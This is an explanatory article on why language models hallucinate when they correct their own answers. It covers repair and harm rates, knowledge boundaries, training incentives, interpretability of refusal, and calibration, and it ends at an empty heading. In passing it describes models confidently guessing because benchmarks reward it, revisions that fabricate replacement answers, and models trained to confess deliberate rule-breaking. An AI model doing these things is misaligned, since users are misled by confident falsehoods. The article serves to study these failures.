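# How gaps in a language model's knowledge cause hallucination when it corrects an answer

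## What post-hoc correction is and how it can add errors

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Any information about the world that the model can produce without a source document comes from these parameters. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge; a plainer word is memory. Post-hoc correction changes a model's answer after the model has generated it, without changing the parameters. The original answer is the draft, and the answer the correction step produces is the revision.

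Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a small-town theatre opened, gets "1931", and asks the chatbot to double-check. If the model has the right year in memory, it may produce it on a second attempt. If it doesn't, it has no new information to work from, but it may still repeat 1931 or give another year, such as 1928, in the same confident tone. The request can also lead the model to change 1931 to a wrong year when 1931 was correct.

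### The steps of a correction

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts correction methods by when they are applied. Training-time correction updates the model's parameters, for example when developers fine-tune it on human ratings of its answers. Generation-time correction steers an answer while the model is still writing it. For example, a second program might score each step of a solution as it appears and keep only the promising ones. Post-hoc correction starts once the text is complete. This is sometimes necessary, because nobody can judge a whole summary until it is finished. Post-hoc correction also works on commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot access.

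A correction starts from the draft. The same model or another one checks the draft for faults, and the system may then search for documents relevant to the doubtful points. Finally, a model writes the revision, which can repeat the draft unchanged. Pan and colleagues compare the drafting model to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the refiner to the treatment, though one model can fill all three roles.

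In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model three prompts in turn, asking it to answer a question, review its answer, and answer the question again with the review in view. One of their review prompts reads, in part, "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." They called this intrinsic self-correction, but "unaided correction" is more descriptive because the model has only its own memory and reasoning to work with. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) includes shorter procedures. Some ask the model for a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE, and others ask immediately for a final answer.

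A check can find different errors when it uses information from outside the model. If the answer is code, a system can run it and give the model any error message. The theatre's opening year can't be tested this way, so the evidence has to come from a person or from retrieval, which means fetching documents from a collection or the web and adding them to the model's input.

### What counts as a hallucination

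A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Factuality hallucinations contradict the real world or cannot be verified, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, a supplied text, or the answer's own logic. In the survey's example, a summary of a passage about the Nile changes the river's origin from the Great Lakes region of central Africa to the mountain ranges of central Africa. A reader can find this error by comparing the summary with the passage, without knowing any geography.

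An answer can be true about the world but unfaithful to the text the model was given. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. They conclude that every count of hallucinations depends on a reference to check claims against and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

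Researchers have not settled on one scheme for classifying hallucinations, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the categories in use overlap. Researchers also disagree about claims that nobody can check. Huang, Yu and colleagues count an invented "Parisian tiger", supposedly wiped out by the building of the Eiffel Tower, as a fabrication. Liu and colleagues would label a claim "unknown" if an evaluator cannot assess it, rather than automatically calling it a hallucination.

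When a model corrects a factual answer without outside help, we judge the revision by whether it is true. When the model uses retrieved documents, we also judge whether the revision is faithful to them. A revision can be faithful to a web page and still be false because the page is wrong.

### What a model can and cannot answer from memory

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it can reliably answer from memory and what it cannot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, give the idea a formal shape. They treat a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, all of them different ways of asking for the same thing. A model passes on one pair when it assigns the right answer a probability above some threshold ε. That yields four types of knowledge:

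- *Prompt-agnostic known knowledge*: the model passes on every phrasing that testers try. The capital of France is a likely case for any current model.
- *Prompt-sensitive known knowledge*: the fact is in the parameters, but only some phrasings bring it out. A model might give 1648 as the year of the Peace of Westphalia, and a different year when the question describes the treaty without naming it.
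- *Model-specific unknown knowledge*: people know the answer, but no phrasing gets it from this model. An example is the winner of a village election that took place after the model's training data ends.
- *Model-agnostic unknown knowledge*: no human knows the answer, so no model can be expected to. What Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday is presumably lost for good.

The prompt-sensitive type and the model-specific unknown type are hard to tell apart in practice. Testers can try only a handful of phrasings, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish the outward boundary, which contains the knowledge that tests can observe, from the parametric boundary, which contains all the knowledge in the model's parameters. Both lie inside a universal boundary, which contains everything humans know.

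The type of knowledge involved largely determines what a correction can achieve. A second attempt is a new prompt, which can elicit a fact that the first one missed, so the survey lists self-refinement among the remedies for prompt-sensitive knowledge. For model-specific unknowns, it recommends outside sources or further training. For questions that nobody can answer, it recommends refusing or asking the user for clarification. But models tend to answer for all four types of knowledge because training rewards plausible guesses, and a wrong draft does not show which type of gap produced it.

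*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a small experiment on errors that look like real gaps in knowledge. It follows 81 trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public parameters, got wrong and still got wrong after one request to reconsider. Further requests had corrected one of the 81 by the third turn and three by the tenth. Stating the right answer in the conversation, in various wordings, corrected between 75% and 95% of them. Some of those corrections are surely copying. The errors were also selected for being stubborn, so the figures are weak evidence about wrong drafts in general. Still, ten turns of reconsidering added almost no new facts to the conversation.

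### The possible outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A correction step then turns 7 of the right answers into wrong ones. It also changes 15 of the 30 wrong answers, making 6 of them right.

| Draft | Revision | Outcome | Questions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Preserved | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | Harmed | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Repaired | 6 |
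| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Unchanged error | 15 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Fabricated replacement | 9 |

The revisions contain 16 false answers that were not in the drafts (the 7 harmed answers and the 9 fabricated replacements). These are more than half of the 31 answers that are wrong at the end, even though accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%.

Many evaluations merge the last two rows of the table. Zhang, for instance, counts both as persistent errors, though Huang, Chen and colleagues separately count wrong answers that changed but stayed wrong. The distinction matters for studying hallucination because an unchanged error existed before the correction step, whereas a new wrong answer was produced by it. A user may also have more reason to trust the new answer, since it has supposedly passed a check.

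Fabricated replacements are not rare. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, tracked how five models' answers changed when the models corrected them without help. The models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Of the wrong drafts that stayed wrong, 56.1% kept the same answer and 28.1% changed to a different wrong one. For 69.6% of the worsened answers, the model's review had reported an error in a correct draft.

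Yes/no questions can't show a model replacing one wrong answer with another, because switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one, even if the model doesn't know the fact. Yes/no benchmarks therefore can't measure how often models swap one invented date or name for another, and they count lucky switches as repairs.

The table leaves out abstention, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Accuracy scores usually count abstentions and false answers alike as misses, although the two are very different for the reader. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) counts them separately. Its test covers 468 cases in which the model gpt-oss answered correctly from complete evidence. With the same evidence and an added turn insisting on a wrong answer, the model no longer answered correctly in 67 of these cases. It abstained in 34, adopted the wrong answer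 in 19, gave some other wrong answer in 12 and gave no single answer in 2.

### When correction pays

The net effect on accuracy depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the accuracy of the drafts, *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong drafts that the revision turns right) and *h* the harm rate (the share of right drafts that it turns wrong). Wrong drafts make up 1 − *a* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *a*)*r* to accuracy, and harm takes away *ah*:

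change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Correction raises accuracy only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Zhang and Reitich (2026) both derive the same formula. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich stresses that it is just arithmetic and involves no assumption about how models behave. In the invented example, *r* is 6/30, or 0.2, and *h* is 7/70, or 0.1. A wrong answer is therefore twice as likely to be repaired as a right answer is to be harmed, but at 70% accuracy it would have to be more than 2.33 times as likely for correction to help. With the same two rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would gain 5 percentage points, and one that started at 90% would lose 7.

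The requirement rises steeply with the model's accuracy. Reitich points out that *a*/(1 − *a*) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a correction step that makes more than one in 19 correct answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

Two of Zhang's results show how the net effect of correction depends on a model's starting accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 of 1,089 wrong drafts (35.0%) and harmed 44 of 230 right ones (19.1%). Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17%, with few right drafts to harm. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong drafts (122 of 349) and harmed only 5.4% of its right ones (159 of 2,921), yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It had started at 89%, where the repair rate must be about 8.4 times the harm rate to break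 even, and the actual ratio was 6.4. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show which model is better at correction.

Correction can increase the number of right answers even if it repairs few wrong drafts, as long as it rarely harms right ones. *REIN* (2026), a method that combines reflection on a draft with abstention, repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and harmed 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%), for a net gain of 60 right answers.

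A model's *r* and *h* also vary with the task, the prompt and the available information. Zhang gave 11 models five different correction instructions for the same BoolQ drafts, and the instructions that pushed harder for a change increased harm more than they increased repair.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Evaluators often publish only the accuracy before and after correction, which doesn't show how many errors the model repaired or how many right answers it made wrong. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang, Chen and colleagues. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one round of unaided correction. It could have repaired none of its 9 errors and made 8 right answers wrong, repaired all 9 and made 17 right answers wrong, or anything in between.

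A score that barely changes is just as ambiguous. In Zhang's GSM8K records, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after correction, and no answer switched between right and wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 because correction fixed 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong.

Evaluators can calculate *r* and *h* by scoring each draft together with its revision. This scoring still misses cases where the model replaces a wrong answer with a fabricated one, because an answer that is wrong both times counts as neither a repair nor a harm. A correction step could replace every wrong date in a set of drafts with a new wrong date and leave every right one alone, and its repair rate, harm rate and change in accuracy would all be zero. To detect these replacements, evaluators have to compare the wrong answer in each draft with the one in its revision.

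## Why models answer beyond what they know

Wrong drafts and fabricated replacements often both occur because the model lacks a fact and writes something plausible instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three separate times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

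### Where the boundary comes from

Models learn facts best when their training text repeats them. Albert Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The training text also ends at a cutoff date, so it doesn't cover later events. Some earlier information is missing too, such as medical records, company files and archives that their owners don't publish.

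Outdated and noisy training data also make hallucination worse, according to *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026). For example, a model may have learned very firmly who a town's mayor is, but be wrong because of last month's election. If it checks that answer against its memory, it will not find the error.

A model that lacks an answer because of these limits may still give one. Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no entry for a name, a language model always has something to write, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. "I don't know" is only one of those continuations, and training determines how often the model writes it.

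### How pretraining produces false statements

In pretraining, developers train a model to match the statistics of a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will generate errors on some kinds of fact even if every sentence in its training text is true.

Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. A classifier then sees a mixture. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as this classifier: the tester looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and accepts the statement if the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where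 |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If *m* is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong, and *e* is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes, then

*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero if the model assigns the accepted statements the same total probability as the training distribution does.

The inequality follows from counting the classifier's mistakes. The classifier accepts a false statement only when the model gives that statement more than 1/|*E*| of its probability, so the share of errors that the classifier accepts can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. The true statements that the classifier rejects have some total probability in the training distribution. A calibrated model gives the same total probability to all the statements below the threshold. At most |*V*|/|*E*|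 of that can go to true statements, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

The inequality is strongest for facts like birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, no classifier can tell the right date from the others, so *m* is close to 1/2 and *e* is close to 1.

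#### Facts that appear once

To estimate how much is missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text contains 100 statements of someone's birthday. Eighty are about celebrities who each come up several times, and 20 are about people who come up exactly once. Turing's method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that the next such statement is about somebody new. If a base model imitates this source, about 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be about people it has never read about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The model may have memorised the 20 people who came up once, but the method counts them only to gauge how many others never came up.

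The formal version covers questions as well as free-standing statements, and it leaves out any training example whose answer is "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, *N* the number of training examples and *k* the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

*e* ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

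With *s* at 20%, *k* at 364 and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it gives no information. The bound can't be made much tighter for large *N*, because the same theorem describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about *s*.

#### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes clean training data, a single way to write each answer, and users whose questions follow the same mix as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail. The theorem also assumes arbitrary facts, meaning each right answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays fit this assumption fairly well, but few other facts do. For example, a model that has never read where a Hungarian poet was born can still make a good guess at the country.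 Because *s* falls when the training text repeats more of its facts, a larger corpus can also push the bound towards zero.

Published criticism applies mainly to an earlier version of the proof, by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version defines truth only by the source text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This objection applies less to the 2025 proof because it starts by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, and a valid statement need not appear in the training text.

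More importantly, the result covers only calibrated models, and post-training can change calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. They also describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". So the theorem doesn't show that a chatbot must still invent birthdays after post-training.

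Models also make errors when no fact is missing. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. A second attempt with more careful reasoning can correct a miscount like this because the question contains the necessary information.

### Why guessing scores better than admitting ignorance

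Post-training could teach a model to stop at its knowledge boundary, but the usual tests reward it for carrying on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for guessing is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

When abstaining scores 0 and wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. This is true even of guessing a person's birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

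Suppose two models each have the knowledge to answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 8 right, and scores 68. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it gave 32 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a helpful answer that contains hallucinations. If benchmarks took points off for wrong answers, guessing would no longer always be the best strategy.

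The calculation proves that guessing is optimal under such scoring, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's behaviour comes from the scoring. Developers also train against guessing. Google's team included examples that encourage refusals in Gemma 2's training data and reported better factuality, as Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues note in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024).

The same incentive applies to revisions. If a draft has a 10% chance of being right and the best alternative has 15%, a correction step that developers tune for accuracy should switch to the alternative. The new answer would still be wrong 85% of the time, but withdrawing the answer would score nothing. Search doesn't remove the problem, because guessing still scores better than withdrawing the answer when the search finds nothing useful.

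### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Fine-tuning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers written by people or other models. These answers may contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Several researchers suspected that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew beforehand, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

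- *HighlyKnown*: the top answer is always right.
- *MaybeKnown*: the top answer is right with some sets of examples but not others.
- *WeaklyKnown*: the top answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is.
- *Unknown*: no answer is ever right.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the Unknown examples, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. Separate runs with one group of examples each show how large the damage could be:

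| Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on all test questions: early stop, then 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions: early stop, then 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5%, 40.0% | 98.7%, 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6%, 43.2% | 98.4%, 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2%, 35.4% | 95.0%, 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5%, 25.8% | 95.6%, 55.8% |

The last row shows that after long training on Unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had previously got right every time. The training may have erased the answers to those questions or only made them harder to elicit, and the scores would be the same in either case.

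Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to the results from their mixed datasets. Learning Unknown examples equal to half of the dataset was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 4 percentage points, while learning the same number of known examples was associated with a gain of nearly 4. They used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, which is reasonable when a model always answers. As remedies, they proposed stopping training early or filtering out the Unknown examples.

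*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings from later research on what a model learns from such examples. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. And after a model learns a new fact, the name in that fact becomes more likely to appear in unrelated contexts. The first finding suggests that fine-tuning could also teach a model to admit ignorance, if the example answers to unfamiliar questions did so.

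*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests fine-tuning on data aligned with what a model already knows. Its benchmark mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, which contain false premises or invented concepts. Models trained with one version of the method, Recall Rewrite, refused a much larger share of the unanswerable questions than those trained with the alternatives. They also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse any question.

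### How a familiar name can switch off refusal

Training explains why guessing is common, but not why a chatbot often declines to answer about one person and invents details about another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe a possible reason they found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the network from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced each other, then checked the result by changing features in the original model. The model normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when they suppressed its Texas features and activated those for California, it wrote "Sacramento".

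*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's own summary of the research, reports that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people and things, a finding it describes as counter-intuitive. Features that respond to familiar names inhibit this refusal, so Claude answers when a name activates them and otherwise declines to answer.

This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the particular fact. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* calls this a misfire. The familiar name removes the refusal even though the fact is missing. The model still has to write something, and its general knowledge of the person makes some continuations more likely than others, so the answer can be specific and fluent but wrong.

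An example from Kalai and colleagues fits this pattern, though nobody has traced its internal cause. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave titles on plausible topics in machine learning or algorithms, but none had the right title or year. ChatGPT correctly named Carnegie Mellon University, which would make its invented title more convincing.

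The evidence from Claude has large caveats. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. They offer the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how often each one operates.

#### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues had found similar signals in the smaller Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some internal features were active almost only for one group. An "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while a "known" feature responded to the correct names, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

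The researchers then changed these features artificially, a technique called steering. Strengthening the unknown feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the known feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

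Steering also affected recall. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, carry facts from the position of a name to the position where the model writes its answer. The unknown feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and the known feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that fine-tuning reused a familiarity signal that pretraining had already created.

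One of their tests resembles a user's request to double-check. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a given name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known feature slightly increased this tendency.

#### Tests of the account in other models

If recognition and factual knowledge are separate, a model should be able to recognise a name and still get facts about it wrong. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering the recognition features affected this false belief the same way it affected true ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extends the work to Polish and reports that steering suppresses abstention as easily as it induces it.

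A model can detect that a name is invented without using that information to decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal direction, a pattern of activity across many units, that perfectly separates invented names from real ones. This direction doesn't cause refusal, and it makes the words that would begin one less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model had about a 99% chance of beginning its answer by copying the first part of the name. A much larger part of its internal activity, mostly devoted to this copying, outweighed the detection signal.

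Models also differ in how often they refuse to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 62.9% of the questions in the factual test PopQA, with a Qwen3 model that refused 1.7%. Llama had two separate signals, one for whether an attempted answer was right and one for whether the model would refuse. A single refusal signal was enough to explain the Qwen3 results, but this finding is less certain because Qwen3 refused so few questions.

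The broadest test so far, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measured each model's preference for answering over abstaining just before the model wrote its first word. The measure is the score of the strongest opening for an answer minus the score of the strongest opening for an abstention, such as "Don't know". A positive difference means the model is about to answer, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

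This margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which ones to decline. But it stayed positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues switched components on and off and traced the decision to typically about 5% of each network's components. The components that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up. Strengthening the components that promote abstaining 1,000-fold left most of the unsupported answers in place.

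That order seems to conflict with the account of Claude, in which the model refuses by default and recognition removes the refusal, but the two findings involve different kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary information, whereas the Claude result concerns familiar and unfamiliar names. A model could decline a question about an unknown footballer by default and still have no mechanism that effectively stops it from answering one about the distant future. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activity of the components they had found. Its accuracy in choosing whether to answer or abstain was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the model's own margin, so the models contained useful information about their limits that their answers didn't reflect.

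## How well models recognise what they do not know

A correction step needs some sign that the draft may be wrong. Without outside evidence, that sign has to come from the model's own confidence, so unaided checking depends on how well confidence predicts whether an answer is correct. Researchers measure confidence in several ways, which can give very different results for the same answer.

### Ways to measure confidence

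The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own words. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model writes "1931" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. This number can understate the model's confidence, because "1931" and "It opened in 1931" are the same answer but each gets only part of the total probability. A related measure, entropy, is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Outsiders often can't see these numbers. Mason and Anand (2026) note in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that GPT-3's interface gave users token probabilities, while the newest commercial models typically return only text.

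Stated confidence is a chatbot's reply when asked how sure it is, for example a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". The model generates this reply like any other text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

Researchers can also put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this called semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning before comparing them. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

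semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If nine of ten samples give 1931 as the theatre's opening year and one gives 1928, the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. If the samples split 4, 3, 2 and 1 among four different years, it rises to 1.85 bits. If all ten give 1931, it is zero, even if the theatre opened in 1934. Semantic entropy therefore detects unstable guesses but misses falsehoods that the model has learned firmly.

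A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so using one requires access to the model's internals. Researchers train it on answers they have marked right or wrong, then test whether it can judge new ones.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced two widely used measures in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), they showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to estimate from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. P(True) suits checking a draft, while P(IK) could stop a model before it writes one. P(True) worked better when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. P(IK) generalised only partly to new kinds of task, where it was poorly calibrated.

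### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence suggests. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

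Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The model is 10 points too confident in the first group and exactly calibrated in the second, so the ECE is 0.05.

That is a small error, but the confidence scores don't help much in finding the 30 wrong answers. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. In the example, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and the two tie in 1,000, so the AUROC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or 0.62.

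*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Conversely, a model that reports 90% confidence for every right answer and 70% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 80% would catch every error.

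Developers can often correct a model's calibration by mapping each confidence level to the accuracy they observe at that level. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this for the stated confidence of four models. The ECE fell from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.03 or less. The AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60 because the adjustment kept the answers in the same order of confidence.

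When a model's confidence poorly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the model must withhold many right answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also meant withholding 52% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers withheld was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached 0.95.

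### Have models become more aware of their limits?

Yona and colleagues argue that, for models without search tools, most progress on short factual questions has come from storing more facts in the models, and much less from improving their ability to tell what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that improving this ability is inherently difficult.

Published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. According to one simulation, a model at any of these values would have to discard a large share of its right answers to become reliable.

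Several failures would make sense if models often lack any internal sign of an error. Probes that detect falsehoods in one dataset tend to work poorly on others. Some hallucinations come with high internal confidence. Training models to confess to misbehaviour worked for deliberate rule-breaking but not for hallucinations. Models that reason at length before answering often hallucinate more and abstain less.

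The last piece of evidence is a plot of results from SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. Most leading models attempted nearly every question and made many errors. The models that were more accurate on the questions they attempted achieved this by refusing many others, and none combined broad coverage with few errors.

This evidence supports the claim that the confidence signal is weak. It is less convincing about what drove models' progress, because the plot only compares models at one time. Researchers would need to track knowledge and discrimination separately across several generations of models to find out. The failure of current probes doesn't prove that the information is missing, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that better probes might find it.

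#### What AA-Omniscience measures

A benchmark that separates wrong answers from abstentions can partly test the claim. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models work without search, and the instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers in these four groups,

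accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index takes away a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. If a guess has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so guessing is better than abstaining only when *q* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues found that other benchmarks give models an incentive to guess however unlikely they are to be right, and this scoring removes it. However, the instructions don't specify the size of the penalty. Two models that recognise their limits equally well could therefore score differently because one guesses more readily.

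The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model got wrong or declined to answer, whereas an ordinary error rate is the share among all questions. A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more often, even if it is no better at choosing when to abstain.

#### The results in 2025 and 2026

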